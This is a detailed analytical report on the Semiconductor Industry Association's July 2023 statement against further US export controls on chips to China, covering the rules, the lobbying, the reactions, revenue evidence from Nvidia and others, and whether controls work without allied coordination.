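# The Semiconductor Industry Association's July 2023 Statement Against Further Chip Export Controls on China

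## What the association asked for in July 2023, and why then

On 17 July 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main trade body of American chipmakers, asked the Biden administration to add no further restrictions on chip sales to China until it had consulted industry and experts about their effects. The United States had first restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China as a whole nine months earlier, in October 2022. By July, news outlets were reporting that a second, tighter set of rules was weeks away, though the government did not issue it until October 2023.

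SIA says it represents 99% of the American semiconductor industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of chip firms outside the United States. David Isaacs, its vice president of government affairs, gave the Senate the same 99% figure in 2025 (Isaacs, 2025, *Testimony of David Isaacs*). The South China Morning Post noted that SIA's members include Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia. The heads of those three firms were in Washington on the day SIA published its statement.

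An export control requires a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how may go to certain places or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A licence requirement is formally weaker than a ban because a company can always apply, but how much weaker depends on how BIS judges applications. For some buyers, BIS presumes it will refuse. BIS also uses the Entity List, which names foreign companies and bodies to which exports need a special licence.

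### The October 2022 rule

The government had begun with individual companies. On 1 September 2022, news broke that it had blocked Nvidia and AMD, two leading American designers of AI chips, from selling their high-end chips to China. That partial disclosure caused weeks of confusion, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The full policy followed on 7 October.

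*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the rule. Companies now needed a licence to sell China certain high-performance computing chips or computers containing them, to send it items for use in a supercomputer, or to supply a factory in China that made chips above a set level of sophistication. For logic chips, which process data, that level was three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. For DRAM, a computer's working memory, it was a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, and for NAND flash, which stores data, 128 layers or more. BIS presumed it would deny licences to supply Chinese-owned factories, and decided case by case for factories owned by multinationals. The rule also covered chipmaking tools and items that might help a Chinese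 firm learn to build such tools itself.

Some provisions reached beyond goods shipped from the United States. Americans now needed a licence to help certain Chinese plants develop or produce chips. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad if their makers used certain US technology, software or equipment. The extension covered advanced computing items, items for supercomputers, and more of the foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

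BIS issued these controls as an interim final rule, as Berkeley Lab noted in a summary, so they had legal force before BIS took public comments. This is relevant to SIA's later complaint about consultation. The restrictions on manufacturing items took effect on the day of filing, the limits on US persons five days later, and the chip and supercomputer controls on 21 October. Companies had 60 days from publication to comment, so the whole rule had been in effect for weeks by the deadline. BIS did report that it had briefed and consulted close allies, and it included a temporary licence to reduce the short-term effect on supply chains.

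### What officials were planning by July 2023

BIS still had to finalise the rule, and officials planned to strengthen it in the process. Bloomberg Law's *US Is Planning New AI Chip Export Controls Aimed at Nvidia* (2023), published on 28 June, described a Commerce proposal to make it harder to sell some AI chips to China without a licence. One target was the A800, which Nvidia had designed after the October 2022 rule to fall just within its limits. Early in 2023, Nvidia also adjusted its flagship H100 to comply. A Wall Street Journal story, summarised in Fox Business' *US weighs new restrictions on AI chip exports to China*, reported that Commerce could act as early as July and that the government was considering restrictions on leasing cloud services to Chinese AI companies, which could otherwise rent computing power they were unable to buy.

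By mid-July, a source had told Reuters that Washington seemed close to tightening the limit on the computing speed of AI chips but had not picked a threshold (*Chip companies, top US officials discuss China policy*, carried by The Business Standard). Leonard and King (2023) reported in *Chipmaker CEOs head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China* that the package would also cover chipmaking equipment and would reflect negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands. The administration was also preparing an executive order to restrict some American investment abroad. Nearly all of this came from unnamed sources, and SIA had no published draft to criticise.

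The missing threshold partly explains the timing, since anyone who wanted to influence the number had to speak before officials chose it. Leonard and King gave another reason: the companies did not expect to stop every measure, but they saw an opportunity in the White House's attempt to repair relations with Beijing and planned to argue that new controls would spoil it. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had recently been to China, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen went in July.

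### The statement, clause by clause

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023) has two paragraphs, an argument followed by a request.

SIA opened its argument by praising the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which created a $39 billion subsidy programme for chip manufacturing and a 25% tax credit for building chip plants, worth an estimated $24 billion. It argued that national security needs a strong American chip industry, that Washington had just acted to strengthen that industry, and that losing access to China would undermine the effort. This was a shrewd opening because it tied sales to China to a policy the administration was proud of. But subsidising factories is different from finding customers for their chips, and SIA offered no evidence in the statement of how far one depends on the other.

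SIA then described China as the world's largest market for "commodity semiconductors". The phrase is odd in this context because commodity chips are standard parts that many firms sell in bulk, while the October 2022 rule and the reported plans dealt with advanced AI chips and the tools and factories used for advanced production. SIA may have feared that broad or unclear rules would also restrict ordinary sales, or that Beijing would retaliate against those sales, as was already happening to the American memory maker Micron. SIA spelled out neither concern in the statement, so the administration could easily have answered that ordinary chips were still selling.

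SIA objected to "repeated steps" to impose restrictions that were "overly broad, ambiguous, and at times unilateral". A unilateral control is one that a country imposes without matching controls in other supplier countries. SIA warned that these steps risked making the American industry less competitive, disrupting supply chains, creating market uncertainty and provoking further retaliation from China. Lost competitiveness might take years of missing revenue to show, whereas uncertainty can set in before officials have issued anything. Retaliation had arguably begun, since China had just moved to restrict exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need.

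SIA did not estimate the size of any of these harms, and its statement contains no revenue figure. In its coverage of the statement, the Business Standard cited SIA as saying that buyers in China purchased $180 billion of chips in 2022, out of $555.9 billion worldwide. The newspaper described that share as more than a third, but it is 32%. The $180 billion includes chips from every supplier, so it is not an estimate of American sales or of the sales that new controls would put at risk.

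In the second paragraph, SIA first called on both governments to ease tensions and talk. It then urged the administration alone to refrain from further restrictions "until" it engaged more extensively with industry and experts. They would assess the impact of "current and potential restrictions" to determine whether the controls are "narrow and clearly defined", "consistently applied" and fully coordinated with allied governments.

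SIA asked for a pause that would end once the administration had consulted and assessed the impact of the controls. Read literally, the request did not require the controls to pass the tests. An administration that consulted at length, found its draft badly coordinated with allies and issued it anyway would have met the request as written, though surely not as SIA meant it.

Most of the tests correspond to complaints in the first paragraph. "Narrow" answers "overly broad", "clearly defined" answers "ambiguous", and "coordinated" answers "unilateral". "Consistently applied" matches none of the complaints, and SIA did not explain what inconsistency it had in mind. It may have meant licensing. Qualcomm, for instance, was the only company with American permission to sell mobile phone chips to Huawei.

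SIA asked the administration to pause only the next round of controls, not to repeal existing ones. The assessment it wanted would cover both current and planned rules, which left room to argue later for loosening the current ones. SIA did not oppose all controls. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that, in a longer report later that month, SIA recognised a need for a "narrowly tailored and multilateral approach" to controls that address national security. In the July statement, SIA set no deadline, proposed nobody to carry out the assessment and gave no measure of "narrow".

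SIA had been milder when the original rule came out in October 2022. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022), it said it was assessing the impact and working with members and the government to ensure compliance. It said it understood the goal of national security, and it urged the government to implement the rules in a targeted way and with international partners. SIA therefore wanted narrow controls shared by allies from the first day. But in October it took the rules as given and commented on how to implement them, while in July it objected to adding more. The July statement also dropped the acknowledgement of the government's security goal and mentioned national security only as something that depends on a strong chip industry.

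The tone changed partly because the Semiconductor Industry Association had had time to study the rules. Its *SIA Member Update* from October 2022 promised members that staff would continue to assess "these complex rules", and a lobby tends to be polite about rules it is still assessing. Nine months later, SIA knew what the rules did and had reason to expect more controls. The trade press noticed the change, and Fierce Sensors' *Chip trade tells Biden to cease more sanctions on China* described the July statement as an "extraordinary step".

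### The meetings and the lobbying money

Chief executives Pat Gelsinger of Intel, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm met officials in Washington on the same Monday. Blinken's participation is the best documented, because the State Department confirmed on the record that he had talked with chip company chief executives about the industry and its supply chains. For Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, National Economic Council director Lael Brainard and national security adviser Jake Sullivan, The Business Standard relied on one anonymous source, who cautioned that not every official would meet every company. Lee's *US-China tech war* also cites the State Department for Blinken but only "reports" for the others. According to National Review, Bloomberg had reported beforehand that Raimondo, Sullivan and Brainard planned to join a meeting at the White House.

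Bloomberg's *Chip CEOs Urge US to Study Impact of China Curbs* (2023), published that Friday and also based on unnamed sources, gives the fullest account of what the executives said. They asked the administration to study the impact of its restrictions and to pause before adding new ones, almost exactly what SIA had requested. They also warned that controls could harm American leadership of the industry, and Gelsinger linked Chinese orders to Intel's planned factories in Ohio. One executive went further than SIA and argued against the existing limits on AI hardware. Officials listened but made no commitments.

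A second source told Reuters that the talks also covered faster payment of the CHIPS Act money, which Raimondo's department controlled. The companies were asking the same officials for subsidies and for restraint in export controls on China, which may be why SIA centered its statement on the connection between the two.

American law requires organisations that lobby to disclose their spending and subjects every quarter. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) declared $370,000 in lobbying spending for January to March 2023, or about $1.5 million a year if the other quarters were similar. That sum covers nine issue areas, including matters that have little to do with China, such as visas and the helium supply, so it doesn't show how much SIA spent on export controls. SIA listed export licences, the Entity List and the Export Control Reform Act under trade. The bodies it lobbied on trade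 included the Commerce Department, the State Department, the National Economic Council and the National Security Council, where Raimondo, Blinken, Brainard and Sullivan respectively worked.

SIA's filing for July to September, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2023), has almost the same trade entry. Under defence, SIA now also listed the export control and outbound investment parts of the annual defence bill, and a separate Outbound Investment Transparency Act. Two of its members, Intel and Qualcomm, had lobbied against earlier attempts in Congress to restrict outbound investment, National Review reported, and the CHIPS Act passed in 2022 without such a provision.

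Intel spent far more on lobbying than SIA did. An OpenSecrets analysis published by AllSides puts Intel's federal lobbying above $6 million in each year from 2022 to 2024. A good part of the 2022 total went to a different campaign, for the CHIPS subsidies. The Hill's *Intel hiked lobbying spending by 65 percent amid chip subsidies push* reported that Intel spent a quarterly record of nearly $1.8 million from April to June of that year as it pressed for them.

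Nvidia made the chip that officials most wanted the controls to cover, yet it spent little on lobbying. Legis1 puts its spending at roughly $350,000 a year before 2025, without separate figures for 2022 and 2023. If that estimate is close, Huang did not need a large lobbying operation to be heard in July 2023. Nvidia has since built one. It reported spending over $1.7 million in the first half of 2025 alone, and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) described it as a leading contributor to the technology industry's record lobbying spending.

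### First replies in Washington and Beijing

The White House responded the same day to the charge that the restrictions were too broad. A National Security Council spokesperson told Reuters that the government's actions had been "carefully tailored to focus on technology with national security implications", but did not address the request for a pause.

Some Republicans in Congress objected before SIA published its statement. On Friday 14 July, Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired a House committee on competition with China, said he was alarmed that American chief executives "continue to advocate for weaker export controls", Leonard and King reported, and he called for tighter ones. The companies were actually lobbying against an extension of the controls, and SIA would ask only for a delay. But Gallagher was partly right, because Nvidia had already designed a chip to fit just under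 the 2022 limits, and keeping those limits unchanged would let through more computing power than the officials who wrote them had probably intended.

Representative Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued more directly for an update. In the committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* (2023), he supported the October 2022 controls and called it vital to update them to curtail China's use of advanced AI for military purposes or human rights abuses. He added that the White House "must put national security ahead of commercial interests". Senator Marco Rubio accused the three chief executives, whom he identified by company, of putting profits first. None of the three politicians addressed SIA's claim that the commercial interest was itself a security interest, which was the premise of the whole first paragraph of its statement.

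SIA's Chinese counterpart received the statement more warmly, which probably did not help SIA in Congress. On 19 July the China Semiconductor Industry Association issued its own statement, quoted at length in *US threatens global collaboration in semiconductor industry* (Ma, 2023). The Chinese association cited SIA's statement by title and presented it as echoing the concerns of American industry leaders. Both statements warn about supply chains and the competitiveness of American firms, but SIA had addressed both governments and complained of Chinese retaliation, while the Chinese association blamed only American measures. The Chinese association also claimed that the Chinese market "accounts for more than 80 percent of the global basis". It did not make clear what the percentage measured, and no reading fits easily with SIA's figure of about a third of world chip purchases.

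Sullivan gave the most considered reply, at the Aspen Security Forum on 21 July. He agreed with the executives that controls should follow a "small yard, high fence" approach, meaning strict limits on a small set of technologies, but said the administration's controls already did. He pointed out that most sales of American-designed chips to China had continued without interruption. Bloomberg interpreted his remarks as a hint at more curbs, though only after robust discussion with the companies they would affect. Sullivan was therefore offering SIA the consultation it had asked for, but not a pause during the consultation or a formal study of the impact.

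President Biden signed the investment order first, in August. Razdan reported in *US chip industry calls for ‘vital’ access to Chinese market* that within hours SIA asked for final rules that would let American chip firms compete in key markets, including China. SIA also mentioned that the industry was still waiting for its subsidies.

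## Do lost China sales weaken the American chip industry?

SIA made its economic case in one paragraph of the July statement, and the argument can be broken into four steps. First, China is the largest market for American chipmakers. Second, their revenue there pays for research and factories. Third, export controls take away a significant part of that revenue. Fourth, with less to spend, American firms lose their technological lead, which weakens national security because the country's armed forces and economy depend on that lead. SIA gave its figures elsewhere, mainly in formal comments to BIS, and company executives gave others. These figures support the claim about the size of the Chinese market far better than the claim about what controls have cost.

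### The size of the Chinese market

In comments to BIS on the October 2022 rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) said that China accounted for 36% of US chip revenue in 2021. The association (2024) later said that China accounted for 35% of US chip sales in 2022 and 31% of chip sales worldwide.

The figures in The Business Standard's July 2023 article put China's share of world chip sales at 32%, but this share is less reliable because the figures mix two years. The newspaper's world total, $555.9 billion, was for 2021. In 2022, sales were $180.3 billion in China and $573.5 billion worldwide, according to SIA totals reported by JW Insights, a Chinese trade outlet. China's share for 2022 was therefore about 31%, which matches SIA's later comments. The newspaper's "more than a third" would have been right for 2021, when sales in China were $192.5 billion, according to The Edge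 Markets' *Global semicon sales hit record*.

These figures count chips by where they are delivered, not by where the finished products are used. Jones and Lotze, in *Recent Developments in Global Semiconductor Industry*, a briefing from the US International Trade Commission, call China the largest downstream user of chips because its manufacturers build them into electronic products. A chip sold to a phone factory in China counts as a Chinese sale even if the phone ends up in Europe. A chipmaker that can no longer ship to that factory loses the sale, at least at first, but if the assembly work moves to another country, it can sell the same part there. The figures therefore probably overstate how much revenue would be lost permanently.

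Dependence on China also varied a lot between companies. In July 2023 Qualcomm got more than 60% of its revenue from the China region, largely from phone parts, Bloomberg reported. Intel got about a quarter and Nvidia about a fifth. Qualcomm relied on China the most of the three, but it did not have the most to lose from the planned rules, because only a small part of its business was in chips like the AI chips that officials wanted to restrict.

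### What the revenue pays for

Designing an advanced chip costs roughly the same whether the firm sells a million or ten million, so a larger market spreads the cost over more chips. SIA told BIS that American chip companies spend a larger share of their sales on research than any other US industry except pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, and make more than 80% of their sales overseas. It described a "virtuous innovation cycle" in which global sales pay for research, research keeps American products ahead, and better products win more sales. If the cycle works this way, lost sales should lead to less research and weaker products.

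SIA took the phrase from the Boston Consulting Group's March 2020 study *How Restrictions to Trade with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*. The consultancy was not fully independent of SIA, since the two published a joint report the following year. The study came out more than two years before the October 2022 rule, so it could only forecast the effects of restrictions like these.

In a December 2023 assessment of the American microelectronics industry, BIS's own Office of Technology Evaluation acknowledged that controls, by limiting the market, "may reduce…funds available for corporate R&D", as SIA quoted it (the ellipsis is SIA's). The quotation doesn't give the size of the reduction, which a regulator would need to know before deciding whether to accept it.

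Two months earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had avoided the point in its October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS summarised a comment that companies often reinvest their Chinese revenue in research and so keep their edge over foreign rivals. It replied that it agreed that continued trade with China was important. It explained that China's policy of merging civilian and military development makes it hard to identify purely civilian buyers, so it had chosen focused controls that leave civilian trade alone. BIS did not dispute the link between revenue and research, estimate its size or explain why the loss would be tolerable.

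The claim about factories is weaker than the claim about research. Intel's Gelsinger told officials on 17 July that without Chinese orders there would be much less need for projects such as the company's planned complex in Ohio. Two days later, at the Aspen Security Forum, he said that China represented 25% to 30% of semiconductor exports and that he would need fewer factories if the market were 20% or 30% smaller. The arithmetic holds only if American firms lose nearly the whole Chinese market, whereas the plans reported that summer concerned AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Intel's plans for Ohio also depended on subsidies and on customers elsewhere.

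SIA's own numbers further weaken the link between sales in China and manufacturing in the United States. In its 2023 comments, SIA put American chip exports to all countries at $62 billion in 2021, and American firms' share of world chip and equipment sales at nearly half. If the firms had about that share of the chip market alone, the 36% of their revenue that came from China was between $90 billion and $100 billion. They were therefore selling far more in China than the United States exported to the whole world, and much of it must have been made, or at least finished, abroad. That income can still pay for engineers in the United States, but it is much less clear that losing it would close American factories.

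Nvidia offers a more recent test of the research claim. Between the quarter that ended in April 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, its revenue from China fell by more than half, while its research spending rose from about $4.0 billion to $6.3 billion, based on the percentages of revenue in its quarterly report. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion. A company with that much spare cash does not have to cut research when it loses a customer. Nvidia is an extreme case, though, and a firm with thin margins and expensive factories to keep busy might well have to make cuts.

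### How much revenue the controls removed

Sullivan disputed this step of the argument at Aspen, saying that most sales of US-designed chips to China had continued "unabated". He gave no figure, but early sales data are consistent with his claim. In December 2022, two months after the first rule, chip sales in China were 5.7% lower than in November, according to JW Insights, while sales in the Americas fell 6.5%. Sales in China fell 6.3% over the whole of 2022, but the rule was in force for less than three months of that year. TechNode's *China accounted for one third of total semiconductor sales in 2022* (2023) reported that world sales in the fourth quarter were also down 14.7% on a year earlier. If the rule had hit ordinary chips hard, sales in China should have fallen noticeably more than sales elsewhere.

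Sullivan's claim overlooks that a small share of sales can still matter if it is growing the fastest, as AI chip sales soon were. He also spoke only of chips, but the makers of chipmaking equipment had suffered most by then. Bloomberg reported that companies such as Applied Materials had to cut their projections by billions of dollars. SEMI (2023), the trade association for the electronics manufacturing supply chain, counted $28.3 billion of equipment sales in China in 2022, about 26% of the world total and more than in any other market. For toolmakers, the claim that controls removed a significant part of their revenue was already plausible in July 2023.

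SIA also argued that export controls reduce sales of products they do not cover. It told BIS that companies would have to analyse or mark tens of millions of individual products, and that compliance would sometimes cost more than the profit on a legal sale. This is a sensible reason to expect losses beyond the restricted chips, though SIA did not estimate them.

The executives' account is hard to reconcile with large losses. They told officials that Chinese customers had to buy more of the permitted chips to do the work of banned ones, and that good software made up for the weaker hardware. This gives some support to the argument that controls were failing to slow China, but it also implies that American companies had kept those customers.

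Nvidia's later results are the best available evidence, because the company sold the chips the rules targeted and reports its Chinese revenue separately. The annual figures come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, and the quarterly ones come from its report for the quarter ending in April 2026. The percentages are calculated from these figures.

| Period | Total revenue | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | China's share |
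|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $9.7 billion | 22% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $4.6 billion | 6% |

Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters. If a Chinese company buys Nvidia chips through a Taiwanese server maker, the sale counts as Taiwanese revenue, so the reported China revenue only approximates Chinese demand.

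The feared loss of China sales did not appear for almost two years after SIA's statement. Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in the first full financial year after the October 2023 rules, and China's share of its sales hardly changed. The drop came in 2025, after new US licensing requirements for the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia sold in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. Nearly half of its revenue from China for that financial year came in the first quarter.

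Nvidia's Chinese revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was $5.1 billion lower than a year earlier, mostly because sales of Hopper-generation data centre chips, which include the H20, fell from $4.6 billion to nothing. US licences granted in August 2025 allowed some H20 sales, but these produced only about $60 million. From February 2026, the US government also licensed small shipments of the more powerful H200, but by the spring Nvidia had earned nothing from them. Nvidia assumed no data centre computing revenue from China in the outlook it gave with its August 2026 results, and it made the same assumption in November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

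SIA was right that controls can remove a large part of a company's Chinese revenue, as happened to Nvidia once the controls covered the chips its Chinese customers were buying.

### Why the AI boom does not settle the argument

Nvidia grew much larger even as it lost the Chinese market. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. The whole industry grew too. World chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 90% of sales in all of 2022, according to SIA data in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026). tEDmag reported that SIA had earlier relayed a projection of $1.5 trillion in sales for 2026, which SIA attributed to demand for AI infrastructure.

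The growth came from a worldwide rush to build AI data centres, which would have happened with or without the controls, so it does not show that the controls did no harm. To know what the controls cost, one would have to compare actual sales with what sales would have been in the same boom without them, and nobody can observe that.

Estimates of Nvidia's loss from new restrictions depend heavily on what its Chinese revenue is assumed to have been without them. If that revenue had stayed at the previous year's $25.0 billion in the year to January 2026, the loss was about $5.4 billion, or 2.5% of the company's actual revenue. If China had instead kept its 19% share of Nvidia's sales, Chinese revenue would have been nearly $47 billion and the loss about $27 billion. Both estimates treat the previous year as normal, although controls were already in force then.

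Export controls cost chipmakers little during a shortage, because they can sell the chips barred from China to other buyers. 驱动之家's *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (2026), a Chinese news report on SIA's data, described a severe shortage of memory chips and noted that SK Hynix and Micron had sold their entire 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory, the type used in AI servers. The same controls would cost chipmakers much more in a slump, when no other buyers are waiting. SIA's argument could therefore prove right once the boom ends, even if it looks wrong until then.

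Worldwide sales are a poor measure of American strength because they include sales by Korean, Taiwanese, European and Chinese firms. Regional sales are more suggestive. In September 2026, sales were up 124.9% from a year earlier in China and 191.7% in the Americas. China also lagged in October 2025, when sales were up 18.5% there and 59.6% in the Americas, according to Circuits Assembly's *Global Semiconductor Sales Rise 4.7% in October*. Controls on AI chips would produce a gap like this, but so would American cloud companies' decision to build most of their data centres at home.

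### From lost revenue to a weaker country

SIA and the government agreed on the last step of SIA's argument, that a strong chip industry makes the country safer. In the introduction to its October 2023 rule, BIS noted that under the Export Control Reform Act national security requires American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing, and wrote that it had tried not to undercut that leadership. SIA and the government disagreed about how much a given control would weaken the industry.

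But SIA considered only the revenue from sales to China, which helps fund American research. Selling China an advanced AI chip also gives a rival more computing power, and BIS wrote the rules because it believed that China could use such chips to develop weapons and improve military decision-making. SIA's argument is strong for ordinary phone chips, which add little to China's computing power. With the most powerful AI chips, that added power may well outweigh the benefit to American research, and total revenue figures cannot show whether it does.

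Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told officials that the restrictions on some Nvidia chips had only increased demand for rival products, according to Bloomberg. If so, China gets its computing power anyway, and American firms lose both the income and the customer. Nvidia's results give that claim little support for the period when he made it, since Chinese buyers went on to double their spending with the company. The claim is more credible after 2025, when those buyers could no longer buy the H20 freely and had a much stronger reason to switch to rivals.

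### Retaliation from Beijing

SIA's statement also warned that new controls would provoke further Chinese retaliation. Retaliation could add to American companies' losses from the controls themselves, because Beijing can punish firms whose products Washington never restricted. A commenter on the October 2022 rule gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a similar warning. BIS replied that it had imposed the controls for security and not to protect American trade, and that such concerns "cannot deter" it from acting. This reply gives a reason to accept retaliation but doesn't show that China wouldn't retaliate.

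Micron was the most obvious example in July 2023. Bloomberg reported that Beijing's actions had hurt the company's ability to do business in China, but it listed them alongside the American restrictions and did not present them as a response. The timing and the choice of an American chipmaker make retaliation plausible, but they do not show that Beijing would not have acted against Micron without the October 2022 rule.

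The case is somewhat stronger for China's curbs on exports of gallium and germanium. Beijing answered controls on chips with controls on materials used to make them, in the same month that the press was reporting a new round of American rules. Washington took the move seriously enough for Blinken to raise it with the chief executives, according to a State Department spokesman. But China acted three months before the October 2023 rules came out. It may have been responding to the 2022 rule, trying to discourage the next one, or answering Japan and the Netherlands, which had recently issued controls on chipmaking equipment.

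The clearest link is a later antitrust case against Nvidia. Chinese regulators had approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on certain conditions. According to a summary of Nvidia's annual report in Game Industry Library's *NVIDIA 10-K FY2025* (2026), the regulators have now made a preliminary finding that Nvidia broke those conditions by complying with US export controls, which required it to sell degraded products in China. Because the alleged offence is complying with the controls, the link doesn't depend on guessing their motives. Nvidia could face fines and restrictions on its business in China.

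Beijing may also be keeping out chips that Washington now allows. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia wrote that it did not know whether China would permit any imports of the H200. Nvidia faced other obstacles, including a mandatory inspection in the United States and a 25% tariff. If China is refusing the chips, it may be trying to help domestic chipmakers more than to punish America. Washington can no longer restore these sales just by granting licences.

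## Do controls fail when allies do not share them?

SIA's other main argument in July 2023 was that the controls were "at times unilateral" and should be fully coordinated with allied governments. It did not define full coordination, and governments can cooperate on export controls to very different degrees. At a minimum, Washington can consult its allies before it acts, as BIS reported doing in October 2022. Consultation alone leaves allied companies free to sell whatever their own governments permit. Allies can also match the American list of controlled goods, so that a Japanese company needs a licence for the same kinds of machine as an American one.

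Even when allies list the same items as the United States, their controls leave a lot uncovered, because a restricted factory also needs unlisted tools, spare parts and engineers to keep its machines running. The United States therefore also controls end uses (what the buyer will do with an item) and end users (who the buyer is), and limits the servicing that Americans may provide. An ally that copies only the list leaves its companies free to sell unlisted tools and parts to these factories and service their machines.

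In its January 2023 comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Semiconductor Industry Association praised the administration's "serious attempts" to bring in allies but called the October 2022 rule unilateral. It urged BIS to persuade the other producing countries to adopt end-use controls like those that already applied to Americans.

### SIA's case against acting alone

According to SIA, companies outside the American controls could already sell China most of the restricted types of goods and services, or eventually would. SIA argued that when an American firm gives up a sale, a foreign rival makes it, spends the income on research and becomes a stronger competitor, while China still gets the technology that Washington wanted to withhold. SIA predicted that the rule would become "both ineffective and counterproductive" unless close allies soon imposed the same types of control.

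Washington can also control foreign goods through the foreign direct product rule. If a factory in Taiwan makes an advanced chip with American machines, the chip can need a US licence even if it never enters the United States. The US government applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, stopped producing Huawei's chips. But SIA pointed out that the October 2022 rule used this mechanism only for high-performance chips, supercomputers and companies on the Entity List. The mechanism usually did not cover Dutch or Japanese toolmakers' sales to Chinese factories that were not on the list.

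SIA also argued that the mechanism weakens itself. It works only while foreign companies use American technology, software or equipment, so it gives them a reason to replace these with alternatives that Washington can't control. SIA acknowledged that some American inputs could be replaced overnight and others only after many years, though it did not say which. The difference is important because a control that holds for ten years may be well worth having even if it fails in the eleventh, particularly in a field that moves as quickly as AI.

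Companies may design out American parts even where no control applies. By SIA's count, there were nine versions of the foreign direct product rule by January 2023. To apply most of them, a company has to find out whether the foreign equipment that made its product was itself based on certain American technology. SIA expected many companies to avoid American parts altogether so they would not "taint" their products, and thought this might have a far larger effect than the rules had directly. That is plausible, but SIA named no company that had done it.

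SIA then cited the Export Control Reform Act, which requires the president, when controlling end uses, to "seek to secure the cooperation of other governments" in imposing consistent controls. SIA called coordination a statutory requirement, but the act requires the president only to seek cooperation, and to make controls consistent only "to the extent possible", so a president who tries and fails has still complied. SIA had a stronger argument when it cited Congress's finding that unilateral controls are generally less effective for items "widely available from foreign sources". Whether a given item is widely available abroad is a factual question, and the answer differs between chips and tools.

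SIA argued that allies often already had the legal powers. Dutch and Japanese law let the government tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence because of its end use, even if the item is not on a control list. But the United States and its allies began creating such powers in the early 1990s to stop weapons of mass destruction, and using them against a chip factory with mostly civilian customers would be a much bigger political step.

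If diplomacy failed, SIA wanted a temporary policy of granting licences for American companies to supply goods and services for civilian use when foreign providers offered enough substitutes of comparable quality. American firms would then have kept sales whose loss did not benefit the United States. But BIS considered civilian buyers in China hard to identify, and the policy would have weakened Washington's position in negotiations. American officials could no longer have told the Dutch or the Japanese that American companies were already giving up the kind of sales they wanted Dutch and Japanese companies to give up.

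### Chipmaking tools

SIA's argument is strongest for chipmaking tools. ASML of the Netherlands dominates advanced lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with American firms in several other types of equipment, such as machines that etch patterns into chips.

Neither Japan nor the Netherlands had matching controls when SIA filed its comments on 13 January 2023. Japan then added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list, with effect from 23 July. The Dutch government published its own controls on 30 June, and they took effect on 1 September. When SIA complained about unilateral measures on 17 July, neither set of controls was in effect, so the complaint was still accurate, but it would soon be out of date for the listed tools.

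The Dutch controls had large gaps. ASML has never shipped China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in 2023 the Dutch restricted only some of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns. A bill now before Congress would cover more DUV machines and tighten the rules on servicing machines already in China.

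FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that Chinese chipmakers used this gap to import hundreds of older DUV machines and make advanced logic chips with them through multi-patterning, which prints one layer of a chip in several passes to get finer detail. The technique works, but it is slower and more expensive than using an EUV machine.

ASML's sales to China support SIA's claim that partly shared controls are less effective. They are weaker evidence that American companies lost business to allies, because no American company makes comparable lithography machines. The sales may have helped American toolmakers, since a Chinese factory with more lithography machines also needs more of the other equipment that Americans were still allowed to sell. SIA's argument that rivals take the sales American companies lose fits etching equipment much better, because a Chinese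 factory can buy from Tokyo Electron what it can't buy from an American supplier.

### AI chips

In 2023, Chinese buyers had far fewer alternatives for leading AI chips. Nvidia's closest competitors, AMD and Intel, were also American and subject to the same controls. No Japanese, Korean or European company sold a comparable chip on a large scale. TSMC and Samsung could manufacture advanced chips for other designers, but they relied on American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule could apply to them. American controls on these chips were formally unilateral, but that mattered much less than it did for tools because there was no strong allied seller to undercut them.

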